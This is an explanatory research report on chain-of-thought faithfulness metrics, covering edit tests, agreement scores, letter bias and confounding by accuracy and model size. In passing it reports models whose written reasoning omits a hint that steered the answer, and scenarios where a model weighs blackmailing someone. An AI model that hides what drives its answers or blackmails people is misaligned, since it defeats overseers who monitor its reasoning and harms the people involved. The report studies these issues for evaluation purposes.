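# How task accuracy and model size confound intervention-based scores of chain-of-thought faithfulness

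## What is measured when a model's written reasoning is edited

Large language models often answer questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT). In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the hypotenuse is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, adds the three sides, and answers 30 cm. The text looks like a record of how the model reached 30, and many researchers treat it as one. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on CoT, and estimate that 21.7% of them treat the chain as an account of the model's internal computation and base a method or a safety argument on it.

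A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it truthfully describes the model's reasoning. Researchers often test this by removing or altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes. The resulting scores also vary with the model's accuracy, its size and the difficulty of the questions, so a gap between two models may reflect a difference in ability rather than in faithfulness. Interpreting such a gap requires knowing exactly what the tests measure.

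### Reliance, faithfulness and honesty

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, a definition that later work on CoT borrows. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A judge who reads a convincing but false account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend may be worse off than a judge who reads nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness to be a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a counterexample can always be found. And they wanted evaluators not to use the correct answers, since a good method should explain a model's errors as well as its successes. The scores discussed here follow that last rule, because they compare one of the model's answers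 with another, but accuracy still affects them.

Reliance is the degree to which the answer depends causally on the written reasoning. If the model would give the same answer whatever the text contained, reliance is zero. The reasoning is honest if it does not conceal or misstate anything the model could have reported. These properties are easy to confuse. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likens a hint in a prompt to a note slipped to a student before an exam, and calls the student who mentions the note both honest and faithful. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) distinguishes disclosing such a hint from depending on the written steps, and the cases below show why.

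A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning misdescribes how the model reached the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, for example that a professor favours option B, where B is wrong. They picked 40 questions on which the hint clearly made the model choose the hinted answer more often, and for each they took one chain of thought that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the chain after each sentence, pasted the text up to that point under the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the chain they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with a gradual rise. The answer therefore depended on the text, but the text read as reasoning about the subject and left out the hint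 that had steered it. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an omission of this kind may make a chain incomplete without making it unfaithful. Even if these chains are called faithful, they did not fully account for how the model reached its answer, although the answer depended on them.

The opposite case arises with easy questions. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppose the model had first written that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. That sentence would describe the process correctly, but deleting it would not change the answer, because the model can produce "Austin"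 without it.

Honesty is distinct from both. Barez and colleagues report that the same model added 36 and 59 by combining a kind of lookup table for approximate sums with features that do exact addition. However, it described its method as the digit-by-digit carrying that children learn at school. That description is unfaithful, but whether it is also dishonest depends on whether the model had any access to its own method, which a wrong description alone cannot establish.

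Some definitions of faithfulness include reliance. Barez and colleagues require, among other things, that the conclusion depend causally on the written steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) has a similar requirement, called necessity, that the answer come through the chain and not directly from the prompt. On these definitions the sentence about Austin is unfaithful, even if it is accurate. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that the answer's dependence on the chain is neither necessary nor sufficient for the chain to reflect the actual process. It is not necessary because one earlier process may produce both the chain and the answer, as with Austin. It is not sufficient because a chain could argue openly for one reason while its wording covertly conveyed another that affected the answer.

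The dispute is partly about what "faithfulness" means. Someone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought has good reason to want the model to need that chain, since a model that can do without it can also do things that never appear in it. But knowing how much a model relies on its chain isn't enough to tell whether the chain accurately describes the model's reasoning. Comparisons between models need to separate reliance from the accuracy of that description, because greater ability can lower the first without changing the second.

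### The four edit tests

Reading a chain does not reveal how much the answer depends on it, because a chain that runs consistently from question to answer may come from real step-by-step work or from a justification composed afterwards. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness by intervention as well as by consistency. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had already devised four interventions, or edit tests. They applied them to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks, ranging from school science to algebra word problems. For each question they sampled 100 chains and split each into sentences, four on average. After each chain, they used a fixed prompt to request the single most likely answer and recorded the probability the model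 gave each option letter.

In one of the questions, 30% of an imaginary people own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model must find the percentage of the whole people that has at least four. In its chain of thought, it restates the two figures, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and correctly chooses option D.

In early answering, the researchers cut the chain off before the first sentence and after every sentence, and prompt for an answer at each cut. Here the model would answer from the question alone, then with the first figure restated, then with both figures, then with the multiplication done. They record how often the answer at each cut matches the answer after the complete chain. If the model already answers D with an empty chain, the later steps made no difference to the result.

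In the adding-mistakes test, a second model, one without the assistant training, rewrites one sentence of the chain so that it contains an error. Lanham and colleagues found the error plausible at least 80% of the time. They discard everything after that sentence and let the original model write a new continuation. In the television example, the altered sentence put the share of owners with four sets at 20%. The model went on to compute 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The test counts this as a changed answer, although 4.67% does not follow from the error. Xin uses a stricter criterion on an artificial task in which every intermediate state can be computed. An edit counts as followed only if both the continuation and the answer are those that the altered state implies.

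*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes what these procedures measure. Early answering tests whether the model needs its chain of thought, while injecting an error tests whether the chain constrains what the model writes next. The results can differ because a model that would have found the answer without the chain may still follow an error inserted into it.

The model may also reject an inserted mistake because it is false. In nostalgebraist's analogy, a machine takes over a person's voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then returns control just before they name the main language of Paris. "French" is the truthful answer, but an adding-mistakes test would score it as unfaithful. Macar and colleagues found experimental evidence for a related concern. In scenarios where a model weighs whether to blackmail someone, they inserted sentences meant to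 discourage it. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences that the model itself had generated in that context, and their effects on the final decision were also much smaller. These scenarios involve decisions rather than exam questions, but the mistakes that Lanham and colleagues insert also come from outside the model, so their test may understate reliance on the written reasoning in the same way. The test also overstates reliance in some cases, because the model writes a fresh continuation and some answers will change through random sampling alone.

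The two remaining tests examine alternative explanations for why a chain helps. In the paraphrasing test, a model that cannot see the question rewords the beginning of the chain, and the original model continues from there. If the chain helps because its exact wording carries hidden information, accuracy should fall. The researchers reword only the beginning because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, and including them would give it to the original model. In the filler-token test, they replace the chain with strings of dots of varying length, up to the length of the longest chain sampled for the question. If the chain helps only because processing more text gives the model extra computation, the dots should raise accuracy. Accuracy stayed about the same under paraphrasing and did not rise with dots, so the results supported neither explanation.

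### From a curve to a single number

Early answering and adding mistakes each yield a curve: the share of answers that stay the same, plotted against how much of the original chain precedes the cut or the mistake. Lanham and colleagues summarise it by the area over the curve (AOC). A higher AOC means that the answer depends more on the reasoning. Take an invented model whose answers match the final one 60% of the time with an empty chain, 70% with a quarter of the chain, 80% with half, 95% with three quarters and 100% with all of it. The trapezoid rule averages neighbouring points and multiplies by the width of each interval:

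area under the curve = 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.75 + 0.875 + 0.975) = 0.8125

AOC = 1 − 0.8125 ≈ 0.19

Since chains differ in length, Lanham and colleagues compute an AOC for each length and weight it by the fraction of chains with that length.

All those cuts cost a great deal of computation. To compare models of different sizes, the same researchers used a shortcut, which Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, write out as an equation. For N questions,

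agreement score = (1/N) × Σ 1[answer without CoT = answer with CoT]

where the bracket contributes 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. This is the left end of the early-answering curve, 0.60 for the invented model. It points the opposite way from the AOC: high agreement means low reliance. Bentham and colleagues label the quantity "unfaithfulness", after the use that Lanham and colleagues made of it, and the label already contains a conclusion.

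The shortcut ignores the shape of the curve. A second invented model might also match 60% of the time with an empty chain but reach 100% after the first quarter. Its agreement score would be the same 0.60, but its AOC would be only 0.05. Lanham and colleagues defend the substitution by arguing that agreement predicts the results of the full tests well, such as the eight tasks' ranking by AOC. That is decent evidence for comparing tasks within one model, but weaker evidence for ranking models.

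### From an unchanged answer to a verdict

Judging the reasoning from this number takes two inferences. The first is that if the answer did not change, the reasoning was post-hoc, meaning that the answer was already settled internally when the model wrote it. The second is that there is less reason to trust post-hoc reasoning as an account of how the answer came about. Lanham and colleagues put the second inference cautiously, writing that there is "no strong reason to believe that such reasoning would be faithful". They add that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that reasoning which is not post-hoc can still be unfaithful, though it has fewer ways to be so. They also concede that they cannot check any of this against an independent view of the model's internal process.

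The sentence about Austin shows how the second inference can fail, and the first is no more reliable. A model can reach the same answer twice through different computations. It might pick D for the television question from a rough estimate when it has no chain, but work out 7.2% and read the answer off its own text when it has one. The agreement score counts this as a match, which is usually taken to mean that the model didn't use the chain, even though it did use the chain when it had one.

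The argument may still hold as a rule of thumb for a single model despite such cases. Bentham and colleagues note, however, that using the score depends on reading post-hoc reasoning as less faithful, and a comparison between models also requires the inferences to hold about equally well for every model. If unchanged answers more often have causes other than unfaithfulness in one model than in another, the scores will differ even when the models are equally faithful.

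### Confounders and mediators

A confounder influences both variables in a comparison, while a mediator lies on the causal path from one to the other. The relevant variables here are model size, accuracy without written reasoning, task difficulty and the faithfulness score.

Larger models tend to get more questions right without a chain of thought, and a right answer without a chain will often match the answer with one. Accuracy without reasoning therefore mediates the effect of model size on the agreement score. Task difficulty confounds the relation between accuracy and the score, because hard questions lower accuracy without reasoning and may also make a model rely more on its chain. Difficulty also distorts any comparison between models that answered different sets of questions.

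In a comparison of model sizes, the mediator is an ability. *FACT-E* (2026) instead uses "mediator" for the chain itself, which transmits the question's influence to the answer within a single question.

Whether to control for a model's accuracy without reasoning depends on the research question. Accuracy is a possible confounder when a researcher wants to know whether a higher agreement score indicates less faithful reasoning, because it raises agreement and may also give a model more opportunities to justify answers it already has. The researcher should then compare models at equal accuracy. A researcher who wants the total effect of size on the score should not hold accuracy fixed, because doing so would remove part of that effect.

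## How the scores moved with model size and task difficulty in the first experiments

In the experiments that introduced the edit tests, Lanham and colleagues varied both question difficulty and model size, and the scores changed with both. They first tested only the 175-billion-parameter assistant, and chose eight tasks on which they expected written reasoning to help.

### Eight tasks and one model

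AQuA, the source of the television question, consists of algebra word problems. LogiQA contains logic questions from the Chinese civil service examination. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MMLU consists largely of exam questions from 57 subjects, and HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the right continuation of a short text. OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets contain school science questions, with ARC Challenge limited to those that simple word matching does not solve. The table orders the tasks by the model's accuracy without a chain of thought.

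| Task | Correct without CoT | Correct with CoT | Gain in points | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28% | 43% | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 42% | 43% | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 63% | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
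| ARC Challenge | 88% | 90% | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | 96% | 96% | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On AQuA, shortening the chain changed the answer roughly 44% of the time, averaged over all cut points, and the model rarely reached its final answer before the last two steps. On ARC Easy, it nearly always had its final answer from the start. The mistakes test gave values 0.05 to 0.11 higher on every task, though some of that difference may come from random sampling in the fresh continuations.

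Lanham and colleagues found little sign that the chain matters most on the tasks where it improves accuracy most. On LogiQA the chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet the task had the second-highest AOC. The chain must have changed almost as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and it may also have replaced some wrong answers with other wrong ones. On HellaSwag the chain lowered accuracy, yet the AOC was higher than on four of the tasks where it helped. Across all eight tasks in the table, the correlation between the accuracy gain and the early-answering AOC is 0.72, but without AQuA it is −0.10.

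Accuracy without a chain is a much better predictor of the AOC, with correlations of −0.94 for early answering and −0.95 for adding mistakes. These correlations were calculated for this report from the rounded figures in the table; Lanham and colleagues did not report them. Leaving out AQuA hardly changes them. In a linear fit, the early-answering AOC is about 0.06 lower for every ten points of additional accuracy.

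However, the correlation of −0.94 comes from only eight tasks. Its usual 95% interval runs from about −0.70 to −0.99, and even this interval assumes that the tasks are independent, although three of them are school science. The pattern also does not hold in the middle of the table, where accuracy rises from 59% to 71% and neither AOC falls. Because a single model answered all the questions, the correlation describes differences between tasks and cannot show what would happen if a better model answered the same questions.

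Lanham and colleagues considered two explanations for the high scores on AQuA and LogiQA. The model may rely on its chain of thought there because it can do little without it. Or, because both tasks call for logical reasoning, it may be clearer that the answer should follow from the written steps. The table isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because the two tasks that were hardest for the model are also the two that most obviously require logic. To separate them, the researchers changed the model while keeping the task the same, and also changed the difficulty while keeping the kind of reasoning the same.

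### Smaller versions of the model

The first experiments used a series of models from *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether models can avoid biased answers when told to. The eight models have 810 million, 1.6 billion, 3.5 billion, 6.4 billion, 13 billion, 22 billion, 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. All are dialogue assistants trained on the same feedback data with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses people prefer. Comparing models within such a series isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different companies, which differ in many other ways.

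Lanham and colleagues predicted that larger models would depend less on their chains of thought, and so score worse, because a model that can confidently predict the answer without a chain of thought has little use for one. They tested this with the agreement score alone, so the results by size show only whether the answer changes when the whole chain is removed.

The prediction held for the larger models. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, and on most tasks such changes became steadily rarer as size increased from 13 billion parameters. But on every task except AQuA and LogiQA, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than any other model in the series, larger or smaller. Agreement between the answers given with and without a chain falls as size increases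 to 13 billion parameters and then rises, a pattern that Bentham and colleagues call a V-shape. On the original interpretation of the score, the mid-sized 13-billion-parameter model produced the most faithful reasoning on those six tasks.

The researchers had predicted the rise on the right of the V from the models' ability. They suspected that agreement was high on the left because the smaller models were not capable enough to use a chain of thought. They had some evidence for this. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from writing a chain. On four of the eight tasks (both ARC sets, HellaSwag and AQuA), the model that gained the most accuracy from its chain also changed its answer most often.

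This evidence is suggestive at best. A chain of thought can change many answers without improving accuracy, as happened on LogiQA with the largest model, so the lack of a gain doesn't show that the small models ignored what they wrote. A small model may also repeat an answer because it favours a certain option letter regardless of the option's content, a possibility Bentham and colleagues later tested with open models.

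Even if the researchers were right about the small models, their explanation makes the score harder to interpret. High agreement would mean that the largest model did not need its chain of thought, but that the smallest could not use one. "Post-hoc reasoning" is a reasonable description of what a model writes when it already knows the answer, but a strange one when the model answers poorly and cannot use its own steps. Yet the two models could receive the same score, and anyone who saw only the score would call them equally unfaithful.

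### Sums of graded difficulty

School science and algebra differ in many ways, so Lanham and colleagues turned to addition, where they could set the difficulty directly. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. To add 264 and 964, the 175-billion-parameter model split 964 into 900 and 64, then added each in turn to get 1164 and 1228. Given eight two-digit numbers, it added them in pairs to get 181, 140, 79 and 92, then added those to get 492. The problems had no answer options, so the models had to write the number themselves. The two smallest models did not do this consistently, so the researchers left them out.

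On all of these tasks, agreement rose with model size, and at any given size it was higher for easier sums. Writing out the steps usually doesn't change a model's answer to a short sum, but it changes the answer more often when the sum is long.

The left side of the V is missing here, possibly because the smallest models are missing too. The answer format may also matter. A model that cannot add can give many different wrong numbers and will seldom give the same one twice, but a model that cannot answer a four-option question can easily pick the same wrong letter both times. If so, the multiple-choice format accounts for part of the high agreement among small models on the standard tasks.

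Agreement varied with the length of the addition problems, even though they all require the same sort of reasoning. In the size experiment, the score for a single task changed from one model to the next. Both results are evidence against the idea that the logical character of AQuA and LogiQA explains their scores. Limited model ability fits both results, although neither experiment held accuracy without a chain of thought fixed while size or difficulty changed.

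### Ability relative to the task

Lanham and colleagues concluded that on a given task only models "of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to produce faithful reasoning. They inferred that someone who needs a faithful explanation, for instance in medical decision-making, may have to choose a less capable model than the best one available, especially for easy tasks. They presented this as good news, since when one model scores low on a task, another may score better on it.

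A user who follows this advice gives up accuracy for a model that depends on its written steps, but does not necessarily get a truer explanation. A strong model can answer the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas without its written steps. A weaker model might need to write down that Dallas is in Texas before it could name the capital, so switching to it would improve the score, even though its sentence about Texas would be no more accurate than the strong model's.

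The conclusion also implies that the score depends on the task as well as the model. Imagine a model that can add two numbers without writing out its steps but needs them to add sixteen. Its agreement will be high on the short sums and low on the long ones, even though it may be just as likely to describe its reasoning accurately on both. A developer could improve the model's faithfulness score just by testing it on harder questions. Two models can also receive different scores on the same questions because the questions are easier for one of them. In these experiments, the score tracks how able the model is relative to the task, at least once the model is good enough to use a chain at all.

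Xin argues that when researchers report how reliance on written steps changes with model size, they should state it relative to how difficult the task is for the model. In Xin's artificial task, a model tracks four letters through a series of swaps between boxes. With four or more swaps, no model of up to 14 billion parameters did appreciably better than chance unless it wrote out the steps, and larger models followed altered steps more often than smaller ones. Lanham and colleagues saw the opposite trend above 13 billion parameters. With only two swaps, the larger models were starting to succeed without writing out the steps. In the Qwen3 series of assistants, accuracy without steps rose from 9% for the smallest model to 58% for the largest. Xin expects that models will eventually rely less on written steps for such short problems.

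Lanham and colleagues tested only models that had gone through RLHF, and they thought that models without it might depend more on the text they had written, since pretraining teaches a model to continue whatever text it is given. Xin also compared Qwen3 models before and after their further training and found that, from 4 billion parameters upwards, the two versions differed in reliance by at most 0.03. This evidence comes from one family of models and one unusual task, but it does not support the suspicion that training as an assistant explains the 2023 results.

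The dependence on difficulty also appears in much newer models, which write long chains because they were trained to reason before answering. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied early answering to DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On a version of MMLU with faulty questions removed, answers forced at the very start of the chain already matched the model's final answer at a high rate. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the forced answers at first matched the final answer about as often as chance, and the match rate rose gradually as more of the chain became available. The same model can therefore appear to reason after the fact on one benchmark and to depend on its reasoning on another.

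Boppana and colleagues also studied model size, using DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on its output. For each model they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the eventual answer from the model's internal activity. On the MMLU questions, the probes could predict the answer earlier in the chain for larger models, although results for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters hardly differed. This agrees with the right side of the V without relying on changes to the text. They did not extend the comparison to GPQA-Diamond because its questions were so hard for the smaller models that their answers concentrated on certain choices, which would have distorted the measurement.

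## Letter bias and the replication with open models

The V-shape that Lanham and colleagues found comes from one series of models, and nobody outside Anthropic could run the whole series. Bentham and colleagues repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. They asked whether agreement between the answers with and without a chain of thought also rises with size in other model families, once the models are capable enough. They also asked whether the rise begins near 13 billion parameters in those families, and whether the size with the lowest agreement depends on task difficulty. They found that some small models choose the same option letter whatever the question is, which produces agreement unrelated to reasoning.

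### Three families of models

Bentham and colleagues could not retest Anthropic's models because the company's public interface offered only one model size, and the procedure requires inserting text partway through the model's output. They therefore assumed that the original findings were valid and looked for the same pattern in other models.

Llama 2, from Meta, is the closest match to the original series. It has chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all trained with RLHF. Pythia DPO is a set of six much smaller models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's human preference data using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative to RLHF. FLAN-T5 has five sizes from 77 million to 11.3 billion parameters, and Bentham and colleagues added the related FLAN-UL2, with 20 billion. The FLAN models were trained on instructions for more than 1,800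 language tasks but not on human preferences. Only Llama 2 has a model with 13 billion parameters as well as smaller and larger ones.

The replication used the same eight multiple-choice tasks and sampling settings as the original study. To obtain an answer from Llama 2 or Pythia, the researchers appended "So the right answer is (" and compared only the probabilities of the option letters. This method always produces a letter, even if the model's choice is unrelated to the content of the question.

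### Where agreement starts to rise

Bentham and colleagues first ran each model with the answer options in the dataset's order. They then shuffled the options, first using the same order with and without a chain of thought, and then using a different order for each. The table shows the results from their appendix, averaged over the eight benchmarks. It leaves out the FLAN models because some of their figures look wrong. Accuracy is measured on answers given after a chain of thought, with the options shuffled once.

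| Model | Accuracy with CoT | Agreement, dataset order | Agreement, shuffled, same order | Agreement, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 26% | 98% | 99% | 23% |
| Pythia 160M | 25% | 82% | 99% | 23% |
| Pythia 410M | 25% | 88% | 85% | 25% |
| Pythia 1B | 24% | 24% | 36% | 24% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24% | 29% | 32% | 26% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25% | 30% | 29% | 25% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 59% | 58% | 48% |
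| Llama 2 13B | 53% | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 65% | 65% | 62% |

Agreement rises with size in Llama 2, and Bentham and colleagues count this as a successful replication. Because it already rises between 7 and 13 billion parameters, they infer that the point where it starts to rise is below 7 billion. In Pythia they place that point at 1 billion, and they conclude that 13 billion is not a general threshold. Within FLAN-T5, agreement showed no clear trend with size, though it was higher in FLAN-UL2.

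The evidence from Llama 2 is better than that from Pythia. In Pythia, the rise after 1 billion parameters is only about six points, and it disappears in the runs with shuffled options. More importantly, every Pythia model answers at chance level. Lanham and colleagues explained the right side of the V by models becoming able to answer without a chain. That can't explain the Pythia scores, because a model that is right a quarter of the time on four-option questions has no such ability.

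AQuA and MMLU are also exceptions to the average pattern for Llama 2. On both, the 70-billion-parameter model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought less often than either smaller model did. With the options shuffled, the chain of thought raised its accuracy by 10 points on AQuA and 12 on MMLU, its largest gains on any benchmark. This fits the idea that agreement between the two answers stays low where a model still needs its chain of thought.

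Bentham and colleagues repeated the original addition tasks, with 2,000 problems at each level of difficulty, to test whether difficulty determines which model size relies most on its chain. They report only Llama 2, because they could not reliably extract answers from the smaller models. If difficulty has this effect, agreement should be lowest at a smaller size for two-digit sums than for three-digit ones. It was lowest at 13 billion parameters for both, so they found no such effect. They add that three sizes may be too few to show a difference, which seems right, because a low point that is not at either end can then only fall at the middle size.

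### Models that prefer a letter

The smallest Pythia model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought about 99% of the time. Under the original interpretation of the score, this would mean its reasoning is almost entirely post-hoc, even though its accuracy is only about chance.

Its results on TruthfulQA explain the agreement. In the dataset's original order, the correct option is always A, and the model scores 100% without a chain and 98% with one. After Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, it scored 26%, because it had been choosing A every time. This is letter bias, a tendency to choose an option for its letter regardless of its content.

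In Bentham and colleagues' conference slides, the television question has 7.2% as option D in one order and as option E in another, where D is 4.67%. A model strongly biased toward D answers D both times, so its answer changes from 7.2% to 4.67%. The agreement score can't detect this bias because the options normally come in the same order with and without a chain. When the order differs and a match means choosing the same answer, whatever its letter, the smallest model's agreement falls to chance. Bentham and colleagues put the drop at 73 percentage points in the first version of their paper.

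Letter bias can lower agreement as well as raise it, if a model prefers one letter without a chain and a different letter after writing a chain. Pythia 1B seems to do this. On TruthfulQA in the original order, where accuracy is the rate of choosing A, it chose A 10% of the time without a chain and 61% with one, and its two answers agreed on only 14% of questions. On AQuA they agreed on 7%, although random guesses among five options would agree on 20%. Such low agreement would count as evidence of unusually faithful reasoning, even though the model was answering at chance. Letter bias may therefore explain the low point of the Pythia curve as much as it explains the high agreement to its left.

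It is less clear how much of the original V-shape is due to letter bias. In the Pythia family, near-total agreement occurs only in models with 410 million parameters or fewer, and the smallest model that Lanham and colleagues tested had 810 million. In their series, agreement kept falling as model size increased to 13 billion parameters. Letter bias could explain this only if Anthropic's models retained it at much larger sizes than Pythia did. That is possible, since the families differ in training as well as size, but Bentham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test it.

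Newer and larger models are also sensitive to the layout of options. *ABCD* (2026) proposes an evaluation protocol that reduces the variance in accuracy across option orders by two-thirds, with little loss of accuracy. *ABCD* also tested thirteen open models on questions and options made of random words, where guessing would give 25%. It reports that several scored above 95% by using cues such as which letter had been correct in earlier examples. The edit tests discussed here show no such examples, so the size of the effect does not carry over. Still, even a capable model may choose a letter for reasons unrelated to the option's content.

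### The correction for letter bias

To correct the score, Bentham and colleagues measure how often a model repeats a letter when nothing but the order of the options has changed. They put each question x to the model twice without a chain, the second time as x̃, with the options shuffled:

N = (1/number of questions) × Σ 1[letter chosen for x = letter chosen for x̃]

normalised score = agreement score / N

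The idea is to compare the effect of adding a chain with the effect of rearranging the options. If a model nearly always keeps its letter in both cases, keeping the letter is not evidence that it settled on its answer before the chain. N is large for small models and falls with model size, because larger models tend to choose the same option after it moves.

Bentham and colleagues report that this correction makes the high scores of the less capable models low and flattens the V in Pythia. However, N can never exceed 1, so dividing by it cannot lower any score. Under the formula as written, the smallest Pythia model stays near 1 while the scores of models without letter bias rise well above it, so the small models look less unfaithful only in comparison.

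The correction also changes how the score relates to accuracy. Bentham and colleagues plotted the score against accuracy with a chain for every model on every benchmark and fitted a straight line. They report R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. R² was 0.025 for the uncorrected agreement score and 0.740 for the normalised score. When the options came in different orders with and without a chain, it was 0.862. The first version of the paper, which did not yet contain the normalised score, gave 0.91 for different orders. In the three strong correlations, the score rises with accuracy, so more accurate models appear less faithful.

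The uncorrected figure is tiny because agreement is high at both ends of the accuracy scale, so a straight line fits poorly. On ARC Easy, the smallest Pythia model's answers agree about 99% of the time with 26% accuracy, and Llama 2 70B's agree 91% of the time with 91% accuracy. The corrected score separates these two cases, and accuracy predicts it well.

### Accuracy in the denominator

A strong correlation that appears only after a correction may come from the correction itself. This is easier to check with hypothetical models that choose among four options, shuffled so that each option appears in each position equally often.

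| Imaginary model | Agreement, same order | N | Normalised score | Agreement, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Answers A without a chain, B with one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Guesses at random | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Always correct | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |

The model that always answers A gets the same normalised score as the random guesser, as it should, since neither uses the question. But the model that is always correct scores 4, because its letter changes when the correct option moves, so N falls to a quarter and dividing by N multiplies the score by four. N also measures letter bias only in answers given without a chain, so it misses a preference that changes once the model has written one. The model that switches from A to B scores 0, which would wrongly suggest that it relies entirely on its chain.

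The effect of accuracy can be isolated by holding reliance at zero. Imagine a model that knows the answer to a share k of the questions, answers A to the rest, and never changes an answer because of its chain. Its agreement score is 1 whatever k is. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/4

After a shuffle it repeats its letter on a quarter of the questions it knows and on all the others, so

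N = k/4 + (1 − k) = 1.25 − a

and its normalised score is 1/(1.25 − a). That is 1 at chance accuracy, 1.33 at 50%, 2 at 75% and 4 at 100%. The chain does nothing in any of these cases, and the uncorrected agreement score is constant. Dividing by N has put accuracy into the score.

N depends on whether a model follows the content of the options, not on whether its answer is correct. A model that always chose the longest option would also have an N of a quarter and a score of 4, even if its accuracy were no better than chance. But models probably choose the same content in every order mainly because they know the answer, so N and accuracy will usually be correlated. Bentham and colleagues do not discuss this problem, and it makes the R² of 0.740 weaker evidence than it first appears.

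### The correlation without the division

The test with different option orders does not divide by N, and its R² is even higher. So the division cannot be the only reason accuracy and the score are related.

Bentham and colleagues nevertheless prefer the normalised score, because if the answer options are also reordered, a changed answer could be due to either the chain or the new order. The first version of the paper relied on different orders for its main result. In the published version, they moved these results to the appendix and thanked the reviewers for helping them remove a potential confounding variable.

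Putting the options in different orders also lets accuracy affect the score in another way. The imaginary model that knows a share k of the answers will choose the same option twice on all the questions it knows and on a quarter of the rest. Its agreement is therefore k + (1 − k)/4, which is also its accuracy. The real models are close to this, since for each of the three Llama 2 sizes, average agreement under different orders equals average accuracy to the nearest percentage point (48%, 53% and 62%). The match is less exact on individual benchmarks. On LogiQA, Llama 2 70B chose the same option 53% of the time but was right only 39% of the time with a chain, so it chose the same wrong option twice on at least 14% of the questions.

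For Llama 2 alone, the appendix gives 24 pairs of accuracy and uncorrected agreement (not divided by N), with the options shuffled once and kept in the same order between conditions. The R² across these pairs is about 0.87, so the original score was already related to accuracy, at least in this family. The relation is not visible in the pooled R² of 0.025, mainly because the pool includes small models whose answers agree across conditions because of letter bias.

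However, these 24 points come from only three models on eight benchmarks, and about 87% of the variation in accuracy is between benchmarks. All three models score high on ARC Easy and low on AQuA, the pattern Lanham and colleagues had already seen in a single model. When models are compared only within each benchmark, which leaves just the differences between model sizes, R² falls to about 0.5. The published R² values also mix differences between benchmarks with differences between models, because they pool fifteen models and eight benchmarks. They describe how accuracy and the score vary together across all these combinations, not the effect of replacing one model with a more accurate one.

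The correlation between accuracy and agreement, however strong, also can't show whether the score is valid. Lanham and colleagues expected capable models to rely less on their chains, so they would expect agreement to rise with accuracy even if the score measured reliance perfectly. The correlation becomes a problem for the score if accurate answers agree for reasons unrelated to reliance, as in the imaginary models.

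### Weak points in the data

Llama 2 70B and FLAN-UL2 did not fit on a single graphics processor, so Bentham and colleagues quantised them, storing each parameter at lower precision, in 4 bits for Llama and 8 for FLAN-UL2. They cite evidence that such quantisation barely affects performance, so a large distortion is unlikely. But they quantised only the largest model in each family, so any effect of quantisation on agreement would look like an effect of model size.

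Models of different sizes were also not always tested on the same questions. On MMLU with shuffled options, the table lists 4,901 questions for Llama 2 7B, 3,760 for 13B and 500 for 70B. If a smaller sample happened to be easier or harder, that would affect the comparison between sizes.

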